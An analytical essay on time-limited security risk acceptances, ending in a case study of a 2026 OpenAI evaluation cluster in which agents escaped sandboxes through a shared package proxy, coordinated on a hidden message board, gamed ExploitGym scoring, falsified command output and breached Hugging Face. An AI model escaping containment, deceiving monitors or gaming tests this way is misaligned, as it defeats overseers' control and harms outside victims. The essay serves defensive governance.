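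| Trivy | `exp:` or, in the experimental YAML format, `expired_at` | The finding stays hidden | The scanner reports the finding again |
| Snyk | `expires` | The finding stays hidden | The scanner reports the finding again |

When a scanner entry expires, the alert returns, and the next build may fail if the company has set its build system to stop on alerts. The expiry does not affect software that is already running.

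Azure's exemptions have a similar gap. A policy with the "deny" effect blocks new or changed resources that break it, but according to Microsoft's page on that effect, Azure only marks existing ones as non-compliant. The workload therefore keeps running after its exemption expires. The team may not notice until weeks later, when Azure refuses an update to the same resource, and that update could be an urgent fix for something else.

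In Kubernetes, deleting an exception restores the rule for new workloads, but containers that have already started usually keep running. Zoller (2023) describes a troubleshooting container that needs access to the underlying host and should lose its exception once the problem is solved. The operator can put the time-to-live label on both the exception and the container's pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers). Kyverno checks every minute by default, so it deletes both at about the set time. The exception should be deleted first, or Kubernetes may start a replacement pod under the old permission.

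Kyverno's exception format appears to have no field for an end date, since *PolicyException*, a third-party copy of the format, lists none. A ready-made rule, Kyverno's *Expiration for PolicyExceptions*, schedules the deletion of each exception four hours after its creation. That rule relies on older policy types, which Kyverno (2026) deprecated in August and plans to remove in version 1.20, expected in November 2026. An operator that moves its exceptions to the new format but forgets the deletion jobs will have exceptions that never expire. The time-to-live label isn't on the list of removals. Kyverno (2026) also added a function for the current time to its policy language in version 1.17, so an administrator could probably write the end date into the exception as a condition.

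Such conditions can also require compensating controls. Kyverno refuses an exception if any listed condition is false or produces an error, which is the safer default. Kyverno's own example requires the workload to carry two annotations (notes in its configuration), one declaring "strict" network isolation and one giving a security ticket number. But a developer can add both without closing any network route or opening a ticket, so the annotations cannot replace a network test.

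Small mistakes can make a temporary exception permanent. If the expiry date in a Snyk ignore file is in the wrong format, Snyk ignores the finding indefinitely. Even a valid date may be too distant to limit the exception in practice. A mirrored copy of an old ignore file from Snyk's own command-line tool has an entry that expires in 2122. That entry covers a software licence notice, so permanence is reasonable, but the format evidently permits a date a century away.

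Automated checks catch some of this. Microsoft's *Policy waiver exemptions must expire* describes a test that fails any Azure waiver that has no end date or one beyond a set maximum number of days. The other tools need an equivalent test, which should reject dates they cannot read. The team can check the whole mechanism by creating a harmless one-hour exception and confirming afterwards that it has gone.

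### Rules for renewal

Without rules, renewal is the easiest outcome of any review because it takes one signature and disrupts nothing. Suppose a company signs every acceptance for 90 days and renews 80% of them at each expiry. The average acceptance then lasts five terms (1 / (1 − 0.8)), or about 15 months, rather than the 90 days stated on the form, and 41% are still open after a year (0.8⁴).

A renewal should be based on evidence gathered since the last decision. If the reason and the assessment repeat the old text word for word, the reviewer should assume that nobody reassessed the risk and send the request back.

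Each renewal request should also go to a more senior signatory than the last. This makes asking less comfortable and involves someone who does not have to defend the earlier decision. But senior people know less about the flaw and may sign whatever they are given. A half-page summary of what has changed, how much of the exposure limit the company has used and what it would lose by stopping gives them enough information to disagree.

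Many organisations would benefit from limiting renewals, for example to two, after which they must repair the flaw, redesign the service or stop the work. A team can evade the limit by letting the acceptance lapse and opening a "new" one for the same flaw, or by asking for a longer first term. The register should therefore group acceptances by flaw and by control, regardless of ticket number.

Exposure already used must carry over to the renewal, even if the form or owner is new or the scope is slightly different. If a service has used 1.5% of a 2% limit, the next signatory can grant only the remaining 0.5%.

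### The completed record

In the invented example, the operator has moved its GPU customers into separate virtual machines and fills in the record below. Day 0 is the day of signing.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Published Linux kernel flaw that lets local code gain root. CVSS 7.8 as published, 10.0 for this service before controls, 8.8 with them |
| Scope | The kernels inside the virtual machines on 24 named GPU machines, for at most 192 customers at a time. Current model and Python service only. No new machines |
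| Reason | The fixed kernel does not work with the GPU driver. Refusing the risk would mean stopping all GPU sessions |
| Assessment | A customer can probably gain root in their own virtual machine. Chance of reaching another customer's data: 0.5% a week (security owner) or 1% a week (colleague, who dissents). Both figures are guesses. Limit for the whole period: 2%. The team searched the logs from before the move and found no sign of intrusion |
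| Controls | One virtual machine and GPU per customer on a patched host; no outbound traffic; 15-minute storage credentials limited to one customer's files. The infrastructure lead maintains them and the security team tests them every day |
| Risk owner | Chief operating officer, signed on day 0 |
| Expiry date | Day 14 at 10:00. The service then refuses new GPU sessions and ends running ones after four hours |
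| Review triggers | Published exploit, KEV listing, new model, more than 192 customers, failed or missed test, alert unexplained after four hours |
| Exit plan | The vendor promises a compatible driver by day 35. The infrastructure lead tests and installs it. If the exposure limit runs out first, GPU sessions on shared machines stop |

By the first review, the daily tests have all passed, the scope is unchanged and nobody has published an exploit. The vendor has sent a test driver that loads but crashes under heavy use. The security owner estimates that the service has used 1% of its limit, while the colleague estimates that it has used all of it. They can no longer put off working out which estimate is more accurate.

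The team searches a year of old logs and finds five serious attempts to break out of a sandbox. At the security owner's rate, the team would expect about five in 52 weeks, and at the colleague's rate, about ten. If the colleague were right, the chance of finding five or fewer would be about 5%. But the logs are from before the flaw became public, so attempts may be more common now. To offset that, the operator closes GPU access to new accounts. The chief executive renews the acceptance for another 14 days at the 0.5% rate, and the colleague's objection stays in the record.

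Two terms add up to four weeks and a 2.0% chance of compromise, which uses up the limit. The driver is due at the end of week five, and five weeks at 0.5% a week comes to 2.5%, so the operator would exceed the limit even if the vendor delivers on time. The operator could have worked this out on day 0, and the renewal should already include a plan for the last week. The operator could suspend GPU sessions for seven days, reduce the weekly rate, or ask somebody more senior to approve a higher limit.

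On day 24 the vendor moves the release to day 56. Another four weeks under the same conditions would bring the total to 3.9%, almost twice what the company agreed to. The operator should refuse a third term under those conditions and keep to its exit plan, so shared GPU machines stop on day 28.

The operator can still serve some customers by wiping each machine and giving it to a single customer. A program that escapes its virtual machine would find no other customer's work there and would have to attack the operator's central systems to reach any. The security owner puts the new rate at 0.05% a week, which adds 0.2% over four weeks and brings the total to 2.2%. That is still above the limit, so the board's risk committee must openly approve the higher figure, or the GPU service stops altogether.

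Approving 2.2% is defensible because the operator has greatly reduced the rate and is honest about the excess. Approving 3.9% to keep everyone online would be hard to defend, because other customers would bear most of the harm. Keeping to the lower rate is a large sacrifice, because each machine has eight GPUs and only 24 customers can stay. The operator should warn the customers who must leave as soon as the vendor announces the delay, or preferably at the first renewal, so they can move urgent work elsewhere. It should also start planning for different hardware or an older, compatible driver. A vendor that has missed one date by three weeks may well miss another, so the exit plan should not depend on the vendor alone.

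### Reviewing exceptions together

Someone who reviews a single acceptance may assume that the rest of the environment hasn't changed. Suppose that in week three another team gets permission to install packages on the same GPU machines, through a proxy with internet access. The request is reasonable because the team needs only one library for two days. But the kernel acceptance lists closed outbound traffic as a control, and the new permission removes that control even though neither record looks wrong by itself.

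A monthly review should group the register's entries by machine and by control instead of by ticket. For each control, the reviewer lists the acceptances that rely on it and any that loosen it. This reveals controls that support too many acceptances. If twelve acceptances rely on one firewall, its failure should reopen all twelve.

Exceptions can also overlap inside a tool. When two Kyverno exceptions match the same workload, Kyverno evaluates them separately, so an older exception with no conditions can let through a workload that fails the conditions of a stricter one. Anyone who reviewed only the stricter exception would wrongly believe its conditions were in force.

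Reviewers need a complete list, but some tool settings make it harder to compile. Kyverno normally reports an excepted rule as "skip", but an administrator can have it reported as "pass", which makes the exception look like compliance. One Trivy option hides every flaw that has no fix yet, although these are often the flaws that most need a recorded acceptance. The monthly review should use another Trivy option, `--show-suppressed`, which lists the findings that an ignore file has hidden.

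Four measures show whether acceptances are really temporary:

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue | Acceptances past their expiry date with the work still running | The number is zero if the company renews everything on time |
| Age | Days since the first acceptance of that flaw or loosened control | Age looks low if the count restarts at each renewal |
| Renewals | Share of expiring acceptances that the company renews | A low share may mean that teams ask for very long first terms |
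| Closed by repair | Share of closed acceptances that ended in a fix or a restored control | A lower severity rating can close a record without changing anything |

The share of acceptances closed by repair is probably the most informative measure, because it is the hardest to improve without fixing the risks. Managers should still see the other three. A company with nothing overdue, a median age of 14 months and few repairs keeps its register up to date, but its exceptions are in effect permanent. The oldest acceptance should be reported separately, because averages can hide it, and somebody should have to explain it in person.

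### How waivers become permanent

There is little direct evidence on how often security waivers become permanent. US law requires a yearly independent evaluation of each federal agency's information security, usually by its inspector general, and these audits have often criticised overdue plans of action. In the mid-2010s, the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found thousands of unresolved entries in the department's plans. Such counts show that a written deadline does not ensure a repair. They are weaker evidence about waivers, because an overdue plan may be either a decision that someone keeps renewing or a forgotten task. They also come from very large departments, and some are a decade old.

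Companies publish even less. GitLab, a software company, describes in its public staff handbook how employees request exceptions to its security policies. A procedure like this shows what a company intends, but outsiders would need the company's exception register to find out how many exceptions end on time.

Academic research has the same gap. Kholoosi and colleagues found that most of the practitioner research they reviewed offers guidelines and lessons learned, while less of it evaluates particular tools or methods in practice. Few of the studies cover how organisations assess flaws after finding them, which is when they would decide whether to accept a risk. The review also cites a study in which a substantial fraction of known flaws took more than a year to fix, but slow repair is not the same as repeated acceptance. This evidence does not show whether strict renewal rules reduce breaches.

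The best-documented case of repeated waivers comes from spaceflight. The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Gas had damaged the seals on several flights. In July 1985, after finding especially serious damage, NASA imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred further flights until the responsible manager had dealt with the problem or justified flying with it. The manager of the booster project waived the constraint for six flights in a row, according to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. Challenger broke apart on the next flight, in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

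Senior officials who approved the launch told the commission that they had not known about the constraint or the waivers. A rule that sends each renewal one level higher addresses this failure. The morning was also about 15°F (8°C) colder than at any previous launch, and cold made the rubber slower to seal. The six earlier flights were a small sample, and because they took place in warmer conditions, they were weak evidence about this one.

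The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, contrary to the common view that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the remaining margin was acceptable, and came to treat that amount of damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

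Her account suggests that a better form may not solve the problem, because NASA already had elaborate reviews and documented its reasons. Each decision could look sound compared with the previous one while the whole series moved far from the original design, in which gas was not supposed to damage the seals at all. Reviewers should therefore compare every renewal with the first record and the original requirement. A total exposure limit helps because it stays where the first signatory set it unless somebody raises it.

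One accident cannot show how often waivers end badly. Researchers studied Challenger closely because it failed, and no commission investigates a series of waivers that causes no harm. The shuttle also had no adversary, whereas an attacker can wait until defences are weakest. The UK AI Security Institute's open network is a closer parallel, since uneventful runs with older models had made the access look normal, much as earlier safe landings had made the damaged seals look normal.

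## The OpenAI evaluation cluster in 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in mentions no formal risk acceptance, signed record, risk owner or expiry date. But between May and July 2026, OpenAI staff learned several times that agents had got past a restriction, and the work continued. The decisions to continue had much the same effect as accepting the risk. They show what a written, time-limited decision might have changed, and where it would have made no difference.

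### A shared way out

OpenAI's cluster kept each job in its own container, with network restrictions that varied by job. However, the jobs shared a package proxy, and many used the same credential for it. The proxy ran Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself.

OpenAI had deliberately loosened the proxy's controls because agents needed packages. A "downloads only" permission would have matched that purpose, but the proxy did not enforce one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, working with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), explains that agents could leave messages with the minimal permissions needed to install packages. A security owner who had tested the limit before signing could have discovered the problem, because agents had been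 writing files to the proxy since at least 20 April.

The evaluation also gave agents a reason to look for a way out of their environment. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own tests, and some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had built inside the proxy. A risk acceptance could have required OpenAI to leave out every task without a known solution, although dropping the hardest tasks would make ExploitGym a worse test of the strongest models.

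### Six weeks of warnings

On 8 May an agent could not open the files its spreadsheet task required, so it tried and failed to reach the internet through the proxy. Four days later another agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the proxy to get online. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

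OpenAI describes no response to this sighting, and a month later agents were passing the method to one another. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's chronology, however, the explicit decision not to stop a run came in late June.

A written acceptance in late May would have needed an owner who could close the proxy or stop the jobs, so the team would have had to tell that person what it had seen. It would also have had to list the jobs that could keep using the proxy despite a known way out. With the 14-day term from the invented kernel example, the acceptance would have expired on 9 June, 17 days before agents gained administrator rights over the proxy. Keeping it in force until 7 July would have taken two renewals, each requiring someone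 to explain why the way out was still open.

Leaving the route open may also have made the agents more inclined to use it. The message board and the internet access existed while OpenAI was training the research model that led the attack. Agents sometimes earned rewards for tampering with their surroundings, and OpenAI later found that this behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind that model. An exposure calculation that assumes a constant rate of compromise misses this effect, because each extra week of training can teach a model to exploit the weakness. Risk acceptances should therefore exclude training until the route is closed, or expire sooner for training than for testing a finished model.

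OpenAI's clearest decision to let a run continue came on 27 June. The day before, agents had used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the proxy. A monitoring tool then raised an alert about network scanning, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the proxy to exchange messages and move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

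A security owner gives this kind of advice, but OpenAI names nobody who then took responsibility for continuing. A proper record would have listed the controls that still confined the agents, and somebody would have had to test them. Checking the proxy would have revealed two administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening. The on-call staff could reasonably have let the run continue for a few hours while they investigated. But OpenAI mentions no deadline for deciding again, and heavy agent activity continued until the proxy failed late on 4 July.

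While restoring the proxy on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, along with added software that let agents run commands there. OpenAI took the proxy offline and rebuilt it. By the end of 6 July it had also removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the paths that agents had exploited, and restricted the requests they could make. But according to OpenAI, incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board, although responders had identified it on 27 June. If the company had kept a single register entry for the proxy, whoever approved the restart could have read about the late-May sighting and the June alert together.

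Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt proxy failed on 6 July. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July and, according to Wijk and colleagues, started experiments with tens of thousands of agents the next day. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, another attempt to get through the proxy succeeded. OpenAI attributes the renewed access to a separate, previously unknown flaw.

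An owner approving the restart could have limited it to one small batch, assigned someone to watch the proxy's outgoing traffic, and required every run to end after the first outside connection. The permission would have expired when the batch finished. The owner could have set these terms without predicting which flaw the agents would find next.

OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July, so its staff had no new decision to make while the attack developed. On 9 July an agent gained root in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent went through the proxy instead. On 10 July another agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

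Agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July, a little over three days after they regained internet access. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. A rule that outside connections trigger a review could have prompted one three days before the first leak, but only if someone had been monitoring the proxy's outbound traffic. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

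### What OpenAI could have known

The weaknesses behind the incident differ in how much anyone could have known about them beforehand.

| Weakness | Known before agents exploited it? | Could an owner have accepted it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered flaws in the proxy | No | No, only the general risk that such flaws exist |
| One proxy and one credential for many jobs | Yes, OpenAI chose this design | Yes, as a loosened control |
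| Agents using the proxy to communicate and get online | Some staff knew from around 26 May, and responders knew about the message board from 27 June | Yes, and letting the work continue had that effect |
| Linux kernel flaw used on 19 July | Yes, it was public from 4 July | Yes, if the team had found it on the affected machine |

An owner can assume that a complicated service has undiscovered flaws and ask what an attacker who controlled it could reach, even though nobody can knowingly accept a zero-day. In this cluster, an attacker who controlled the package proxy could reach the internet. OpenAI could have filled the proxy with packages in advance and cut its outside connection during evaluations. Agents might still have taken it over and used it to communicate, but they would have needed another way to reach Hugging Face.

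The kernel flaw is the closest match to the invented example. OSV's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) gives the flaw a publication date of 4 July and a CVSS score of 7.8. On 19 July agents noticed that a machine was running a vulnerable kernel, obtained an existing exploit and adapted it. They escaped from one of the proxy's containers, gained root on the host, and moved further into OpenAI's systems. This was six days after the last attack on Hugging Face, so patching the kernel would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

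The public warning signs were weak or late. On 23 July, four days after OpenAI's agents used the flaw, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported that exploit code was public but there were no reports of attacks. WatchStack's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) lists an available exploit and an EPSS probability of only 0.26%. CISA added the flaw to KEV on 27 August, according to Corgea's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026). That was 39 days after the agents used it and one day after OpenAI published its technical report. A copy of the KEV entry, *CVE-2026-53362* (2026), gives agencies until 30 August to fix the flaw.

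A risk acceptance whose only review trigger was a KEV listing would have stayed in force throughout. A trigger for published exploits might have worked, since the agents found a published exploit, but it would have depended on where the team looked. The researchers' announcement on a security mailing list (Lee, 2026, *CVE-2026-53362, CVE-2026-53366*) came about a day after the agents had gained root.

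OpenAI does not say why the machine was still vulnerable. Fixes were already in the main Linux kernel, and UW–Madison said patches for most affected distributions were available by 23 July, along with a temporary setting for machines that could not restart. Perhaps OpenAI's supplier had not yet delivered a patch. If nobody had assessed the flaw, leaving it open was neglect rather than risk acceptance.

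Fifteen days had passed since publication, so a company that allows 30 days to fix high-severity flaws would still have been on schedule. The better reason to hurry was that OpenAI's own agents had taken control of a service on the machine two weeks earlier.

### What outside investigators found

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could fool it, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

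These findings undermine any limit set by treating each run as a separate chance of an incident. One agent's discovery became available to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the group. A team that permits 1,000 runs is assuming that the runs cannot cooperate, so it should test whether one run can leave anything that another can read.

The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the output of some commands. The cases they saw were small tests, and the agents' preparations were visible in the same transcripts. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI is referring to different logs. If an acceptance relies on monitoring as a compensating control, the monitor should use records that agents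 cannot alter.

The investigation cannot settle whether OpenAI's staff made reasonable decisions, because almost all the evidence dated from 7 July or later and the terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. The investigators were not paid, but they acknowledge that they worried harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

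Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's account does not include any employee's reasoning. This omission makes the decision of 27 June hard to judge. The on-call staff may have considered the danger carefully and misjudged it, or they may have been busy with other alerts, and these two problems need different remedies.

### New rules and two restarts

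On 20 July OpenAI required every job in the research cluster to run in a microVM and at first denied all outbound traffic. It blocked access to the package proxy and later removed the proxy from the cluster. Over the following days it shut down the research model behind most of the attack.

The longer-term rules, published in August, bar high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through another service. These jobs may use only a cached service, and only where a particular workflow needs it. Other jobs may fetch live web pages only on a case-by-case basis. OpenAI is also adding separate network controls around the sandbox and around the cluster, so that one failure does not defeat both.

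Case-by-case approval for live pages is an exception process, and OpenAI's other plans include several parts of a sound one. OpenAI intends to specify who may pause work and who may approve a restart. It approves restarts for particular workloads and is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. However, it mentions no end date for permission to fetch live pages, so an approval given for one model could still be in force when a stronger model arrives.

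OpenAI has also set a time limit for unresolved alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Notifying them may take up to another 30 minutes under OpenAI's target. The events of 19 July show how much difference this could make:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
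| 13:03 | Latest time for a pause if staff had followed the later rule and met the notification target |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain root through the kernel flaw |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which would also have changed the decision of 27 June. It still relies on people to act, but OpenAI says it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

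The new arrangements were tested on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But California alleges in a lawsuit that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim. Both accounts could be true, since a person can start reviewing an alert long before anyone stops the run. If they are, OpenAI detected the breach quickly but missed its own deadline for pausing the run.

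OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October. In July it had resumed evaluations two days after discovering the compromise. This time it first had teams of agents attack the environment, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents escaped sandboxes, reached the live internet and communicated across isolation boundaries, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings. The company also moved to offline training environments.

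The October restart was much closer to a justified risk acceptance, because OpenAI had tested its controls against the kind of attacker they had to contain. But OpenAI says only that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist. During a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not verified this.

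OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The test favoured the system because OpenAI had already studied the attack when it expanded the monitoring. In June, a person received an alert and let the run continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if the response had also changed.

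In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will examine monitoring and alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Its review could provide the independent check on safeguards that the August investigation excluded.

### The hindsight objection

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. In its defence, warnings look more obvious afterwards. Models often cheat on tests, but OpenAI describes this as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. Even one of the investigators titled her account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI's technical report does not give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, stopping work for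 each one would have been very expensive.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disagrees, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The figure includes later incidents and does not mean 80 successful attacks, so it is weak evidence of what staff knew in June.

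According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic's incidents support the point that other laboratories made mistakes too. But common practice is weak evidence that a risk was acceptable, particularly for outsiders who had no say in it.

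It is fairer to judge each decision by what a careful owner could have concluded from the facts available on that date. In late May, such an owner could have seen that a network restriction had failed without foreseeing an attack on another company. Halting all training over one sighting might have been excessive, but closing the route or reporting it to an owner would not have been. On 27 June, a few more hours of running were defensible, but an open-ended continuation was not.

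The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to excuse. Staff already knew that agents had taken administrator control of the proxy and run commands on it, so they had reason to expect that similar agents, given similar tasks and the same kind of proxy, would try again. The leaders who did not know about the message board had less reason to expect this, but their own responders had identified the board ten days before the restart.

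Even so, a signed risk acceptance might not have stopped the restart. The repairs looked sound, the first escape attempts had failed, and a risk owner who needed the test results could well have approved it. A 14-day acceptance signed on 7 July would have lasted until 21 July, by which time agents had breached Hugging Face and gained root on one of OpenAI's machines. Restarting with a small, closely watched batch would have protected outsiders better than a two-week expiry date.
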